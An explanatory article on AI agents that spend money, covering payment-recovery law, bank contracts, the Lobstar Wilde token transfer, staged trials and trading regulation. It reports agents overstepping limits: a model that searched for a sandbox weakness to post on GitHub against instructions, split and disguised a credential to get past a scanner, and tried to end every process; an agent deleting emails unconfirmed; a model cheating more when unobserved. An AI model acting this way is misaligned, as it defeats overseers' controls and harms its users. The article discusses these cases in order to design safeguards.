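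A breaker that measures only how fast money is spent would miss a thief who took $40 every ten minutes and, like a daily limit, might block a legitimate rush of orders. Allen and colleagues don't test a breaker, and they leave open which kinds of rules developers can enforce on a blockchain, and how.

They also consider agents that nobody can shut down, such as one that holds its own private key and runs on computers its owner doesn't control. They know of no reliable way to detect and stop such an agent, and pose this as a research question. The danger seems less immediate than the ordinary faults described here. In research they cite, models could do many of the steps to copy themselves onto outside servers but couldn't complete the process, partly because of identity checks. An owner can avoid a simple version of the problem by keeping the key with a signing service.

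### Recovering a payment in the United States

Stopping an agent doesn't return the money it has spent. Suppose an American asks an agent to buy one $200 desk and it buys ten. She gave the agent her payment details, so the law may treat all ten purchases as authorised. Her chance of recovering the $1,800 spent on the nine extra desks depends on how the agent paid.

| Payment | How the owner might recover the money | Who usually bears the loss from an authorised agent's mistake |
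| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card | A refund or a dispute over the goods | The seller if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the owner |
| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | A refund from the recipient; weaker grounds for a dispute | The owner |
| Wire transfer | A request to the recipient's bank, which may fail | The owner |
| Exchange trade | An opposite trade at the current price | The owner, under the broker's terms |
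| Blockchain transfer | The recipient's cooperation, or possibly a court order | The owner |

Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis of US law, explains why credit cards offer the best chance of getting money back. A card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a payment by an agent that exceeded its instructions is arguably authorised. But under Regulation Z, a federal rule, the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that she hasn't accepted or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The buyer might therefore be able to refuse nine desks. If she succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss, although it only filled the order it received.

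Another federal rule, Regulation E, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. If a customer gave an agent her credentials, the law presumes she authorised its payments, even those she didn't intend. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. So the desk buyer would have been safer giving the agent a credit card than a debit card or her bank login.

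State law governs wire transfers and businesses' payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code for each transfer. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if she didn't authorise it. An agent that can complete the procedure can therefore make a payment that its owner is unlikely to be able to reverse.

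The other side of an exchange trade has usually done nothing wrong. US stock exchanges can cancel some trades at clearly erroneous prices, but an agent that buys the wrong share at the market price has made a valid trade. Brokers' contracts leave the loss with the customer. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026), an article by the comparison site Finder, reports that Robinhood's customers assume all the risk of trades by their agents, and that Webull's terms make users solely responsible for verifying each order before it goes through. A Webull user who lets an agent trade overnight is therefore responsible for orders that nobody has checked. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets if a US broker fails, but it doesn't cover bad or unintended trades.

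Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue dollar-linked tokens on blockchains, can freeze them in response to sanctions requests. A freeze prevents the recipient from moving the tokens, but it doesn't return them to the sender, and an accidental payment to an honest stranger isn't a sanctions matter. The sender may not even know whom to ask or sue, because a blockchain address doesn't reveal its owner's name.

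### What banks and agent providers owe the customer

Several large US banks have recently rewritten their contracts to make customers responsible for losses caused by their AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised and say the bank has no duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, although the bank doesn't let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank's customers are responsible even if someone hacks their agent, though this rule doesn't cover Citibank's own AI tools.

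To stop an agent, a Wells Fargo customer must also withdraw its authority, keep proof of having done so, and show the proof if the bank asks, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report. The customer remains liable until the bank has been told. The bank's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where it can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove having told the agent to stop but it continues anyway.

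The customer can reduce this risk by changing her password. A bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that logs in with her password from the customer herself, and the agent can keep logging in until the password stops working. She should still notify the bank because, according to Mondaq, notice of a revocation is one of the few things that can shift responsibility away from her. The banks' terms apply only as far as the law allows, as Realtid points out, so a contract may not settle every dispute.

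US law is less clear about whether the customer can recover her loss from the company that provided the agent. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching every stated preference, but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the company could reply that she never set a minimum connection time. Courts would have to decide such cases one by one. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

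Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that the result may depend on who kept better records. To show that the agent caused the mistake, the woman who wanted one desk would need her original instruction and the agent's order. The agent's later summary may not be enough on its own.

Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* found no specific UK guidance, as of February 2026, on liability for payments that agents initiate. UK authentication rules generally require the payer to know the amount and the recipient, which is difficult when an agent chooses both after the payer has left. A British customer therefore can't assume the American rules on authorised payments apply.

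In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other organisations published the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal to arrange compensation before an agent starts work (Lichtenberg, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, 2026). For a simple service, such as writing a report, the customer's fee would stay in escrow until somebody verified the work. For a task that involves the customer's own money, the agent's provider would also put up collateral, and an underwriter could, for a premium, promise to repay the customer if the agent failed.

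The premium is hard to set. If an agent loses a customer's $10,000 in one job out of 1,000, the underwriter must charge at least $10 per job to cover the losses. If the true rate is one in 100, it must charge at least $100. An underwriter that charges too little could run out of money to repay customers, and the researchers acknowledge that pricing this risk accurately will be the main bottleneck.

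## The Lobstar Wilde transfer of February 2026

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars in tokens but sent him its entire holding, about 52.4 million tokens. Reports valued them at between $250,000 and about $442,000. The agent's owner concluded that nobody had hacked it, and nothing in its wallet blocked the payment.

### From a closed test to a public wallet

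Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran the agent as a personal experiment on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, he writes that for weeks the agent could read and write but couldn't spend money or talk to anyone except him. He found this dull, and within a week he gave it a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, along with access to trading programs and an account on X. He didn't run a small live pilot before giving it that much money and access to the public.

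According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the aim was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and Pash told the agent to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour, gave the agent about 5% of the supply and directed trading fees to its wallet. When people on X begged it for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and mock them in public, a habit Pash enjoyed.

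On the morning of the transfer, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. Its model provider was rejecting every request because the conversation contained a tool name longer than 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

Soon afterwards, an X user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him 52,439,283 tokens (Chloe, 2026, *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*) at 16:32 UTC. He sold them about 15 minutes later for around $40,000.

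The agent probably did not make the transfer out of sympathy, since it replied that it would laugh if the uncle died. It had been giving money to strangers for days with its owner's approval, and only the amount was wrong this time. An honest request for 4 SOL could therefore have ended the same way, though Chloe treats the transfer partly as a trick that worked because the agent couldn't tell a joke from a real request.

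### What Pash thinks happened

OpenClaw keeps recent messages in a conversation that the model reads directly. It also keeps files on disk, such as notes about the agent's identity and tools, and loads them at the start of every session. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to those files, then replaces the older messages with a summary.

This conversation broke before that could happen, so the saving step never ran. The agent had never written down that it owned about 52 million LOBSTAR. It recovered its habit of buying tokens and giving them away from the old logs, but it didn't work out what it owned. According to Pash, it then bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance and mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase.

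Pash blames the 200-character limit for the loss. The crash explains why the agent had forgotten the older tokens, but the blockchain still recorded them. If the agent had checked its balance before the purchase as well as after, it could have calculated how many tokens it had just bought. It also failed to notice that $300 could not have bought as many as it thought. At the prices implied by the $250,000 and $442,000 valuations, $300 would have bought between 36,000 and 63,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the agent's figure.

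### The decimal theory

HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes an X user called Branch who suggested another cause. Branch thinks the agent was trying to send about 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, but sent a thousand times as many because it confused two tokens' decimal places.

Branch says LOBSTAR has six decimals, so one token is a million of its smallest units. If the agent multiplied by a billion instead, which is correct for a token with nine decimals, an order for 52,439.283 tokens would become 52,439,283. Cyberscope, a site that rates the security of tokens, lists a Solana token named Lobstar with six decimals, though it may not be the same one. Branch wrongly gives USDC nine decimals instead of six. But SOL has nine, and the stranger had asked for SOL, so the theory could still be right.

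A conversion fault less easily explains why the agent sent everything it had, because a gift multiplied by a thousand would match the wallet's balance only by coincidence. Pash's explanation predicts the match. The agent had also made several gifts before the crash without this problem, so the fault would have to be new or occasional.

The stranger asked for a little over $300, and Branch's strongest evidence is that 52,439 tokens were worth roughly that much, about $250 at the lower valuation and $442 at the higher. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing a randomly chosen balance by some power of ten brings it within a factor of 1.4 of any given sum about 29% of the time. Still, confusing LOBSTAR with SOL would produce an error of exactly a factor of a thousand, which counts somewhat in Branch's favour.

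Both explanations could be partly true. The agent may have bought its $300 of tokens, received its balance in the token's smallest units, and converted the figure as if LOBSTAR had nine decimals. It would then have read the balance as 52,439 tokens, a believable result for a $300 purchase. If it then told the wallet to send everything, the mistake would have happened as Pash describes, and the agent would have had no reason to notice anything odd. This fits ForkLog's version of Branch's theory, in which the agent misread a raw response from another program. But this combination is conjecture, and it conflicts with Pash's statement that the agent saw 52 million.

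The new session's log of tool calls would probably show what happened. The purchase should also appear on the blockchain shortly before the transfer. SolanaFloor and HodlFM cite blockchain data for the transfer and the sale, but not for the purchase. If the agent bought nothing, the central step in Pash's account is wrong. The agent itself posted that it had meant to send "four dollars", which matches neither theory.

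Some traders suspected the transfer was a publicity stunt. Pash's agent earned fees from the attention, but HodlFM found nothing to confirm the suspicion. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, argues that it doesn't matter whether the transfer was staged, because an agent with a live wallet and no hard limits could fail this way. That is a fair reason to test safeguards against such a failure, but if the transfer was staged, it isn't evidence of how often agents lose money by accident.

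### Why the valuations differ

Most reports value the tokens at a quoted price, and the price was changing quickly. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* and ForkLog value them at $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 after the price rose. SolanaFloor and HodlFM put the value at the time of the transfer at about $441,000 and $442,000. The $250,000 figure is more likely for that moment, because the agent wrote of "a quarter million dollars" that day and HodlFM's post on X used $250,000. When SolanaFloor published its article, the tokens were worth almost $550,000 on paper.

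Nobody could have sold the tokens for their quoted value all at once. Under the pool formula used earlier for the paper account, proceeds of $40,000 imply that the pool held only about $48,000 if the tokens were quoted at $250,000, or $44,000 if they were quoted at $442,000. Either way, the recipient took most of the dollars in the pool. This rough estimate ignores fees, other pools and anyone who bought while he was selling.

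The agent would have faced the same limit, so $40,000 is a better estimate than $450,000 of what Pash could have raised by selling the tokens that afternoon. A patient seller might have made more as the price recovered. The tokens had cost him only $300, and the transfer did not include the SOL he had put in.

The mistake may have been profitable. According to HodlFM, the market value of all LOBSTAR tokens fell to around $600,000 after the sale, then rebounded above $8 million. SolanaFloor reported about $42 million of trading within 24 hours, and the agent's wallet collected fees on those trades. Pash says the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. An owner who looked only at the balance would have seen the original $50,000 grow sixfold in three days.

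### Testing the safeguards

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) review nine incidents, including this transfer. They note that software could check whether a payment broke a cap or a restriction on recipients without establishing the agent's intent. Their system makes such checks after the event and pays compensation from the agent provider's deposit. Pash was both provider and owner, so he would have been compensating himself. Running the same checks before the wallet signed the transfer could have stopped it.

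| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the transfer? | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of $500 per payment | Yes, if the signing service enforced it | The service must be able to price LOBSTAR, or refuse tokens it can't price |
| Cap of 5 SOL per payment | No | The agent sent LOBSTAR |
| Fresh balance check before signing | Depends | What the check compares, and which explanation is right |
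| Allowlist of recipients | Yes | It would also have blocked gifts to anyone new |
| Approval above $1,000 | Very probably | The software must calculate the value itself |
| Test-network rehearsal | Depends | Which explanation is right, and whether the test included old tokens and a restart |
| Kill switch | No | The loss came from one quick payment |

A dollar cap in the prompt would probably have failed, because the agent's own estimate of the transfer, about $300, was under the cap. A signing service would have checked the true number of tokens. Its main difficulty would have been pricing a token only days old, and if it counted unpriced tokens as worth nothing, it would have approved sending the whole balance. A rough price would have been enough to block the transfer, since even the $40,000 the recipient raised was 80 times the cap.

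Pash might most naturally have chosen the cap on SOL, because he had put only SOL in the wallet. That cap would have allowed the purchase of about 4 SOL's worth of tokens, and it would not have limited the transfer that followed.

The balance check is the least certain of these safeguards. The agent did check its balance, and by Pash's account the check misled it. A check that the wallet held enough tokens would have passed. Comparing the balances before and after the purchase would have revealed the error Pash describes, but an agent that then made the conversion error Branch describes could still have sent too much. The harness could guard against both errors by doing a dry run of each transfer and refusing any that would empty the wallet of a token. Chloe recommends checking the wallet after every restart, which would at least have shown the agent the tokens it had forgotten.

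An allowlist would have prevented the transfer by ending the gifts, which were much of the fun. Pash could have kept the gifts by having the agent send them from a second wallet that started out empty. If the harness had moved $300 of SOL into that wallet and the agent had used it to buy the tokens for a gift, sending the entire balance would have been correct. Pash would also have had to clear out any tokens that strangers sent to the wallet between gifts.

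Software that enforces an approval threshold has to calculate the value from the transaction the wallet is about to sign. If it had relied on the agent's estimate, the agent would have reported $300 and the request would never have reached Pash. He would almost certainly have refused if a screen had shown him that the wallet was about to send all its LOBSTAR tokens to a stranger.

The approval rule also has to be kept outside the agent's memory. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes how another OpenClaw agent began deleting emails in bulk that month, although its user had told it to confirm before acting. The user was Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to Hua and colleagues, she thought the agent had lost her instruction when it summarised its conversation. Pash's agent, by contrast,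 lost what it knew because it never ran that summarising step.

A rehearsal on a test network would have had a good chance of exposing a regular decimal fault if the test token had six decimals. Pash would have had to load the wallet with unexplained tokens, restart the session halfway through and ask for a small gift to find the fault he describes. Few developers would have thought of that test, but anyone can now add it to a set of replays.

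A kill switch could have protected only the rest of the wallet, because the transfer was already final when Pash heard about it from people tagging him. Even in a slower failure, Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. But the crash had already stopped Pash's agent for six hours, and he restarted it with full access to its money. If the wallet had stayed locked until he compared its balance with the agent's notes, he would probably have found the 52 million tokens before the transfer.

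### Pash's advice on guardrails

In a post that SolanaFloor paraphrases, Pash wrote that he had focused less on guardrails than on giving the agent desires and autonomy. He advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivation, and to avoid telling it what not to do.

This has some merit as advice about prompts. Before the memecoin tournament on Base, Barton and colleagues found that agents given legal-sounding instructions invented further rules. Pash's instruction to make no mistakes was also useless, since it gave the agent nothing to check. And his agent attracted a large audience by doing things he hadn't planned, and a long list of prohibitions might have prevented those.

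Pash's advice is much weaker when applied to wallets. By his account, the agent was trying to make a small gift, as it had before, so its motives were not at fault and a different personality would not have corrected the number. A cap at the signing service would not have interfered with the agent's personality, and the agent need not have known about the cap until it tried to exceed it. Pash could have followed his own advice in the prompt and still set a limit of $500 per gift.

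Pash is more cautious in his post-mortem. He calls the technology fairly safe when everything works, but says that people who can't read an error message or don't know what a restart erases could suffer real losses. He lists checking a balance before and after a transaction among the habits that protect people like him. He already knew all this and still missed the check, which is a good argument for having software do it. He doesn't propose a spending limit in the post-mortem.

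### Whether to judge the experiment like a product

*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the transfer as an incident that harmed property and communities. That seems harsh if the property is Pash's. He put up his own $50,000, almost all the lost tokens were a gift, and he had promised nobody a reliable service. People may take risks with their own money that a bank may not take with a customer's. He also published his mistake, which gave other developers a fault to test for.

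However, anyone who sold LOBSTAR during the crash may also have lost money because of the agent's error. They had chosen to buy a joke token tied to an experimental bot, and Pash hadn't created the token, so his responsibility for those losses is limited. Risks to people's safety are harder to excuse, even though the money was Pash's. After the transfer, the agent paid strangers $500 each to carry out tasks, and one of them climbed an unnamed peak in the snow, where he could have been hurt.

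OpenClaw should be held to a stricter standard than Pash's experiment because many people give it access to their own accounts. Pash believes its developers had already fixed the bug that caused his crash, and he was running an older version. By his account, though, the harness still had no way to save an agent's unsaved knowledge before such a crash, which could put another user's savings at risk.

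## Deciding when an agent may handle more money

When an owner gives an agent more money because a small trial went well, the decision relies on four premises:

1. The trial resembles the next stage.
2. The agent hasn't changed since the trial.
3. The owner noticed the failures that occurred.
4. Larger sums don't bring new kinds of failure.

If all four hold, the agent should fail about as often in the next stage as it did in the trial. The owner still has to estimate that rate, because an agent that had no failures in the trial may fail later.

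### What 300 clean payments show

If an agent fails on a fraction p of its payments, and each payment is independent of the others, the chance that it makes n payments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 300 payments without a failure, the bound is 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have had only about a 5% chance of that record.

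The true rate may be much lower, but the owner can't rule out 1% on this evidence. If the agent then makes 10,000 payments capped at $50 each, a 1% failure rate means about 100 bad payments and an expected loss of up to $5,000.

An owner can also start from an acceptable loss and work out how many clean payments to require. Those 10,000 payments could total $500,000, so a $5,000 loss is 1% of the money. Limiting the expected loss to 0.1%, or $500, would take 3,000 clean payments. In general, the number needed is three divided by the fraction of the money the owner is willing to lose.

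A single failure in the 300 payments raises the bound to about 1.6%. A developer can reasonably fix the fault and restart the count, but only if every attempt stays on the record. If a developer tries ten versions of an agent that each fail on 1% of payments, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will make 300 payments without a failure, even though it is no more reliable than the others.

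### Where the rule of three breaks down

The rule assumes that payments are independent, but one fault can affect many of them. Suppose an agent makes its 300 payments in 30 sessions of ten, and the most likely fault is in how it starts a session. If a session starts well, all ten payments go well. For that fault, the owner has seen 30 trials rather than 300, so the bound is 10%. Similarly, Lobstar Wilde's earlier gifts were weak evidence of what it would do after a crash and a restart.

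The assumption of a steady failure rate doesn't hold when someone attacks the agent. A thief whose forged document fools the agent can reuse it until somebody intervenes, so the failure rate can jump from almost zero to almost 100%. If nobody tried to cheat the agent during 300 payments, those payments are very weak evidence of how it will handle an attack. The owner can pay people to attack the agent, but the results cover only the methods those people thought of.

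The rule also doesn't account for the size of a failure. The expected loss above was $5,000 because something outside the agent enforced the $50 cap. Suppose instead that an agent has access to $50,000 with no cap, and that each time it pays, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance it sends all of it. The agent has a 74% chance of making 300 payments without a failure. Yet its expected loss is $50 per payment, the same as if a capped agent wasted the full $50 every time.

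### Whether the trial resembles the next stage

No trial matches the next stage exactly, because the next stage involves more money, more freedom or new people. A trial can still be a useful guide if it matches the next stage in the features that cause failures. A card issuer that declines payments over $50 when the agent's customers are colleagues will also decline them when the customers are strangers. Resistance to fraud carries over less reliably, as Anthropic found when its shop agent moved from the office to a newsroom.

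Published results often leave out details an owner needs to make this comparison. Of the 80 trading studies Xia and colleagues examined, only 47 reported how their tests executed orders. A reader of the other 33 can't tell whether the same trades would have gone through on a live exchange.

Trial results can also be misleading if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. The newest evidence is a small experiment by peralice, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often when nothing labelled the task as a benchmark. If an agent that makes payments showed the same gap, 300 clean payments in a test it recognised would support an upper limit of nearly 5% on its rate of bad payments in live use. The gap was much smaller in the previous version of the model, so developers have to measure it for each model.

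An agent is less likely to conclude that it is being tested in a live pilot, because the purchases are real. But it might still do so if it has a $20 allowance and all its customers work for its developer. The developer can run the same tasks with and without such clues and base the decision on the worse result.

### When the agent has changed

An update to the underlying model can change how an agent behaves, even if its owner has changed nothing. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. In a shop, a more agreeable model might grant discounts that the earlier version refused.

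A new prompt can also change an agent's behavior on unrelated subjects. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations after a change to its instructions directed it to give a specific response on that topic. In the tests before the memecoin tournament, even moving one sentence could change what agents paid attention to.

| Change | Evidence it can void | Evidence that usually survives |
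| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Anything about the agent's judgement, honesty or resistance to fraud | Tests of limits that the card issuer or signing service enforces |
| New prompt | Results for any decision that the wording might affect | The same tests of limits |
| New tool or permission | The calculation of the maximum reachable loss | Some evidence about tasks that don't use the tool |
| Memory that grows or disappears | Evidence that the agent keeps track of its money and rules | Tests of limits that don't depend on its memory |

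An agent with a memory changes a little every day. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, warns in a briefing on algorithmic trading that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Zhang's trading agent, for example, added 19 rules of its own in five weeks. Perhaps no single rule justified a new trial, but together they could have made the August results a poor guide to its performance in October.

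It is better, though, to retest an agent in proportion to the change than to send it back to the beginning each time. If every change restarted the process, agents would rarely advance, and owners would be reluctant to fix faults because each fix would erase the agent's record. After a small edit to the prompt, the developer could replay past situations and compare the decisions. A new model calls for the same replays, new attack tests and a period at the old limits. The owner can keep the old model running in the meantime if its provider still offers it.

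### Failures that nobody noticed

A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. If an owner notices a fraction d of failures and sees none in n payments, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For an owner who notices half the failures and sees none in 300 payments, the bound is 2% instead of 1%.

One way to estimate d is to plant known errors in a copy of the payment records and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 15 of 20 has a d of about 75%, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

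*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it.

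This is encouraging for owners who monitor their agents, but the catalogue includes only cases that somebody caught, and most companies choose what to publish. It can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

Even in the card issuer's or blockchain's own records, a failure goes unnoticed until somebody looks. OpenAI found the test-token payment after 91 days, so a month-long pilot that included it would have appeared free of failures when it ended. Before letting an agent handle more money, an owner should allow time for late charges, complaints and refunds.

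### What larger sums change

Some failures don't appear until the sums are large. As the token pool example showed, a small sale barely moves the price, while a large one can bring in far less than the quoted value. An agent that pays suppliers by card in a pilot may have to pay for bigger orders by wire transfer, and those payments are harder to recover. A larger balance is also more attractive to thieves, who may have ignored a wallet holding $50.

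An owner can avoid some of these changes by increasing the number of payments before increasing their size. Making ten times as many $50 payments moves ten times as much money, but each payment is still like those in the trial. Refilling the account in small amounts on a schedule also keeps the balance low, so a thief can take less. This approach works for an agent that buys a shop's stock every day, but not for one whose job is to buy a single $20,000 machine.

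### What trading firms already have to do

Financial regulators have required some of these practices for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading, in which a program sets details such as an order's price, size or timing. The US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The table is based on the EU regulation and the US rule as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

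| Question | EU regulation 2017/589 | US Rule 15c3-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply? | Investment firms that trade by algorithm, and those that give clients direct electronic access to markets | Brokers and dealers that have market access or provide it to others |
| Must the firm test the trading program? | Yes, before deployment and in an environment separate from live trading | The rule sets no specific test, but the firm must review its controls at least once a year |
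| Which limits must it set? | Number of instruments and trading venues; price, value and number of orders; size of positions | Total credit or capital thresholds, price and size limits, and checks for duplicate orders |
| What happens after a change? | A designated person reviews material changes, and the firm retests after substantial ones | The rule has no specific requirement |
| How does the firm stop trading? | It must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | It must reject orders that would exceed its limits, but the rule has no separate kill switch |

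The EU regulation comes closest to staged access. Its introductory text calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring whenever a firm introduces an algorithm, even one that has already worked well at another trading venue. It doesn't specify how long the cautious period should last or what record would justify ending it.

Its kill function covers only orders that haven't gone through, so a firm still needs the other steps of a complete stop.

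ESMA's non-binding briefing says the rules still apply when a program sets an order's details and a person then approves it. ESMA also expects firms to apply limits both to a large order and to the smaller orders a program splits it into. The same check would catch an agent that splits a purchase to get under a cap. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that regulators expect firms to take account of the risks of generative AI when setting these limits.

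Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a customer's agent shouldn't be able to loosen them. But those limits are meant to protect the broker. An agent could lose all of a customer's $5,000 in cash through a series of bad trades without exceeding them.

Neither set of rules imposes duties directly on a private person who lets an agent trade through a broker. The rules can affect the agent indirectly, because the broker has to control the orders it sends to market. According to ESMA, a firm that gives direct electronic access to a client who isn't an investment firm is solely responsible for that client's compliance. An ordinary customer using a phone app may not have that kind of access. Both sets of rules concern financial markets, so they don't cover agents that buy groceries.

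Rule 15c3-5 didn't prevent Knight Capital's failure. The firm paid a penalty to settle charges that it had broken the rule, Mondaq notes. More recent reviews by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, have also found weak controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that left certain types of order out of their checks or set unreasonable limits. An owner who relies on a broker's limits should ask which orders they cover.

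### How OpenAI moved a model back a stage

In 2026, OpenAI took a model out of use after a limited trial revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The trial didn't involve money, but it shows how a developer can withdraw and then restore an agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built for internal use to work alone for very long periods and was available to some staff under monitoring.

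In one case, the model had instructions to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were for entrants to submit through a public GitHub page. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. A half-hour test would have found no violation by the new model either.

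In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when its program ran. A monitor that checked each step separately could easily have missed their purpose.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

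OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed low in severity. It restored limited internal access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI's response is a good pattern to follow for an agent that handles money. The company stopped the model before finishing its investigation, tested the fixes on the original failures, and restored limited access without also expanding it.

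The evidence for restoring access is harder to judge, because OpenAI gives neither the number of replays nor the share of misconduct that the safeguards caught. The replays also didn't reproduce each situation perfectly, so a run free of misconduct might have gone well even without the new safeguards. In one of the low-severity cases, the model tried to end every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Similarly, if an agent tries to send $5,000 and fails only because the network is down, the owner should judge it by the attempt, even though no money was lost.

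The blogger thezvi praises the pause but objects that OpenAI mainly got better at catching the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. OpenAI did also train the model, and forgotten instructions might explain the GitHub post, but they don't explain the disguised credential, because the model stated that it was trying to get around the scanner. The objection is persuasive in that case. Better monitoring can justify restoring an agent's old limits, but raising them also requires evidence that the agent makes fewer attempts.

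OpenAI's report of no serious circumvention also depends on what OpenAI could detect. When it published the report on 20 July, it had not yet discovered the June test-token payment. That payment happened during training, where the monitoring may have been different.

### Starting small or waiting for hard controls

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use. The live trials described earlier support this. Simulations didn't prepare Anthropic's agent for forged board minutes, and nobody had thought to test a memecoin agent's memory after a crash.

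A small live trial can also be worth the money it risks. Suppose it puts $200 at risk and might expose a fault that would later cost $5,000. Even if the agent loses the whole $200, the trial is worth running if it has more than a 4% chance of exposing the fault in time to prevent that loss. Waiting has drawbacks too, because the agent does no useful work and its developer learns nothing about real customers.

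This argument assumes that the trial is small. Pash went live early with about $50,000 and no cap. An agent with a stolen credential or a lease to sign can also cost more than its balance, and some of the loss may fall on people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. No one seems to have been harmed, but a leaked customer list would have been just as hard to take back.

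An owner can let an agent make its first live payment once three safeguards are in place: a separate account without automatic top-ups, a cap that the card issuer enforces and a way to revoke the card. These are quick to set up and keep the trial small. Attack tests, monitoring of long sequences and practice at stopping the agent take more work and can follow during the pilot, as long as the owner doesn't raise the limits until all three are in place.

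Some agents, such as those that sell options or handle other people's savings, could do serious harm with a single action. They need the more expensive controls from the start, because even a small trial risks that harm until something outside the agent blocks the action.

### Writing the criteria down

Before a trial begins, the owner should write down how long it will last and what counts as failure. An owner who sets the standard after seeing the results can always find a reason to continue. Grok 4.20 looked ready for more money after 25 days on Kalshi, but a month later it had lost a fifth of its account.

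In the example below, the owner of a shopping agent is considering raising its cap from $50 to $200 per payment. The figures are illustrative, and an owner with more to lose should choose stricter ones.

| Subject | Condition for moving up | Reason to move down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The same model, prompt and tools throughout, with a log of changes to memory | Any material change that the owner hasn't retested |
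| Payments | 300 in a row without a failure, including 30 restarts | One payment outside the agent's authority, whatever its size |
| Records | Every payment matches the card issuer's records | A payment that the agent left out of its report, or a day without usable logs |
| Attacks | Paid testers fail to get a forbidden payment past the controls | An attack that succeeds, in a test or in use |
| Refused requests | Fewer than one in 100, with an explanation for each | A sudden rise, even if the harness refuses every one |
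| Stopping | The owner stops the agent and cancels its orders within ten minutes in a drill | A drill or a real stop that takes longer |
| Money | The owner can afford the maximum reachable loss at the new limits | Losses above $200 in a month |

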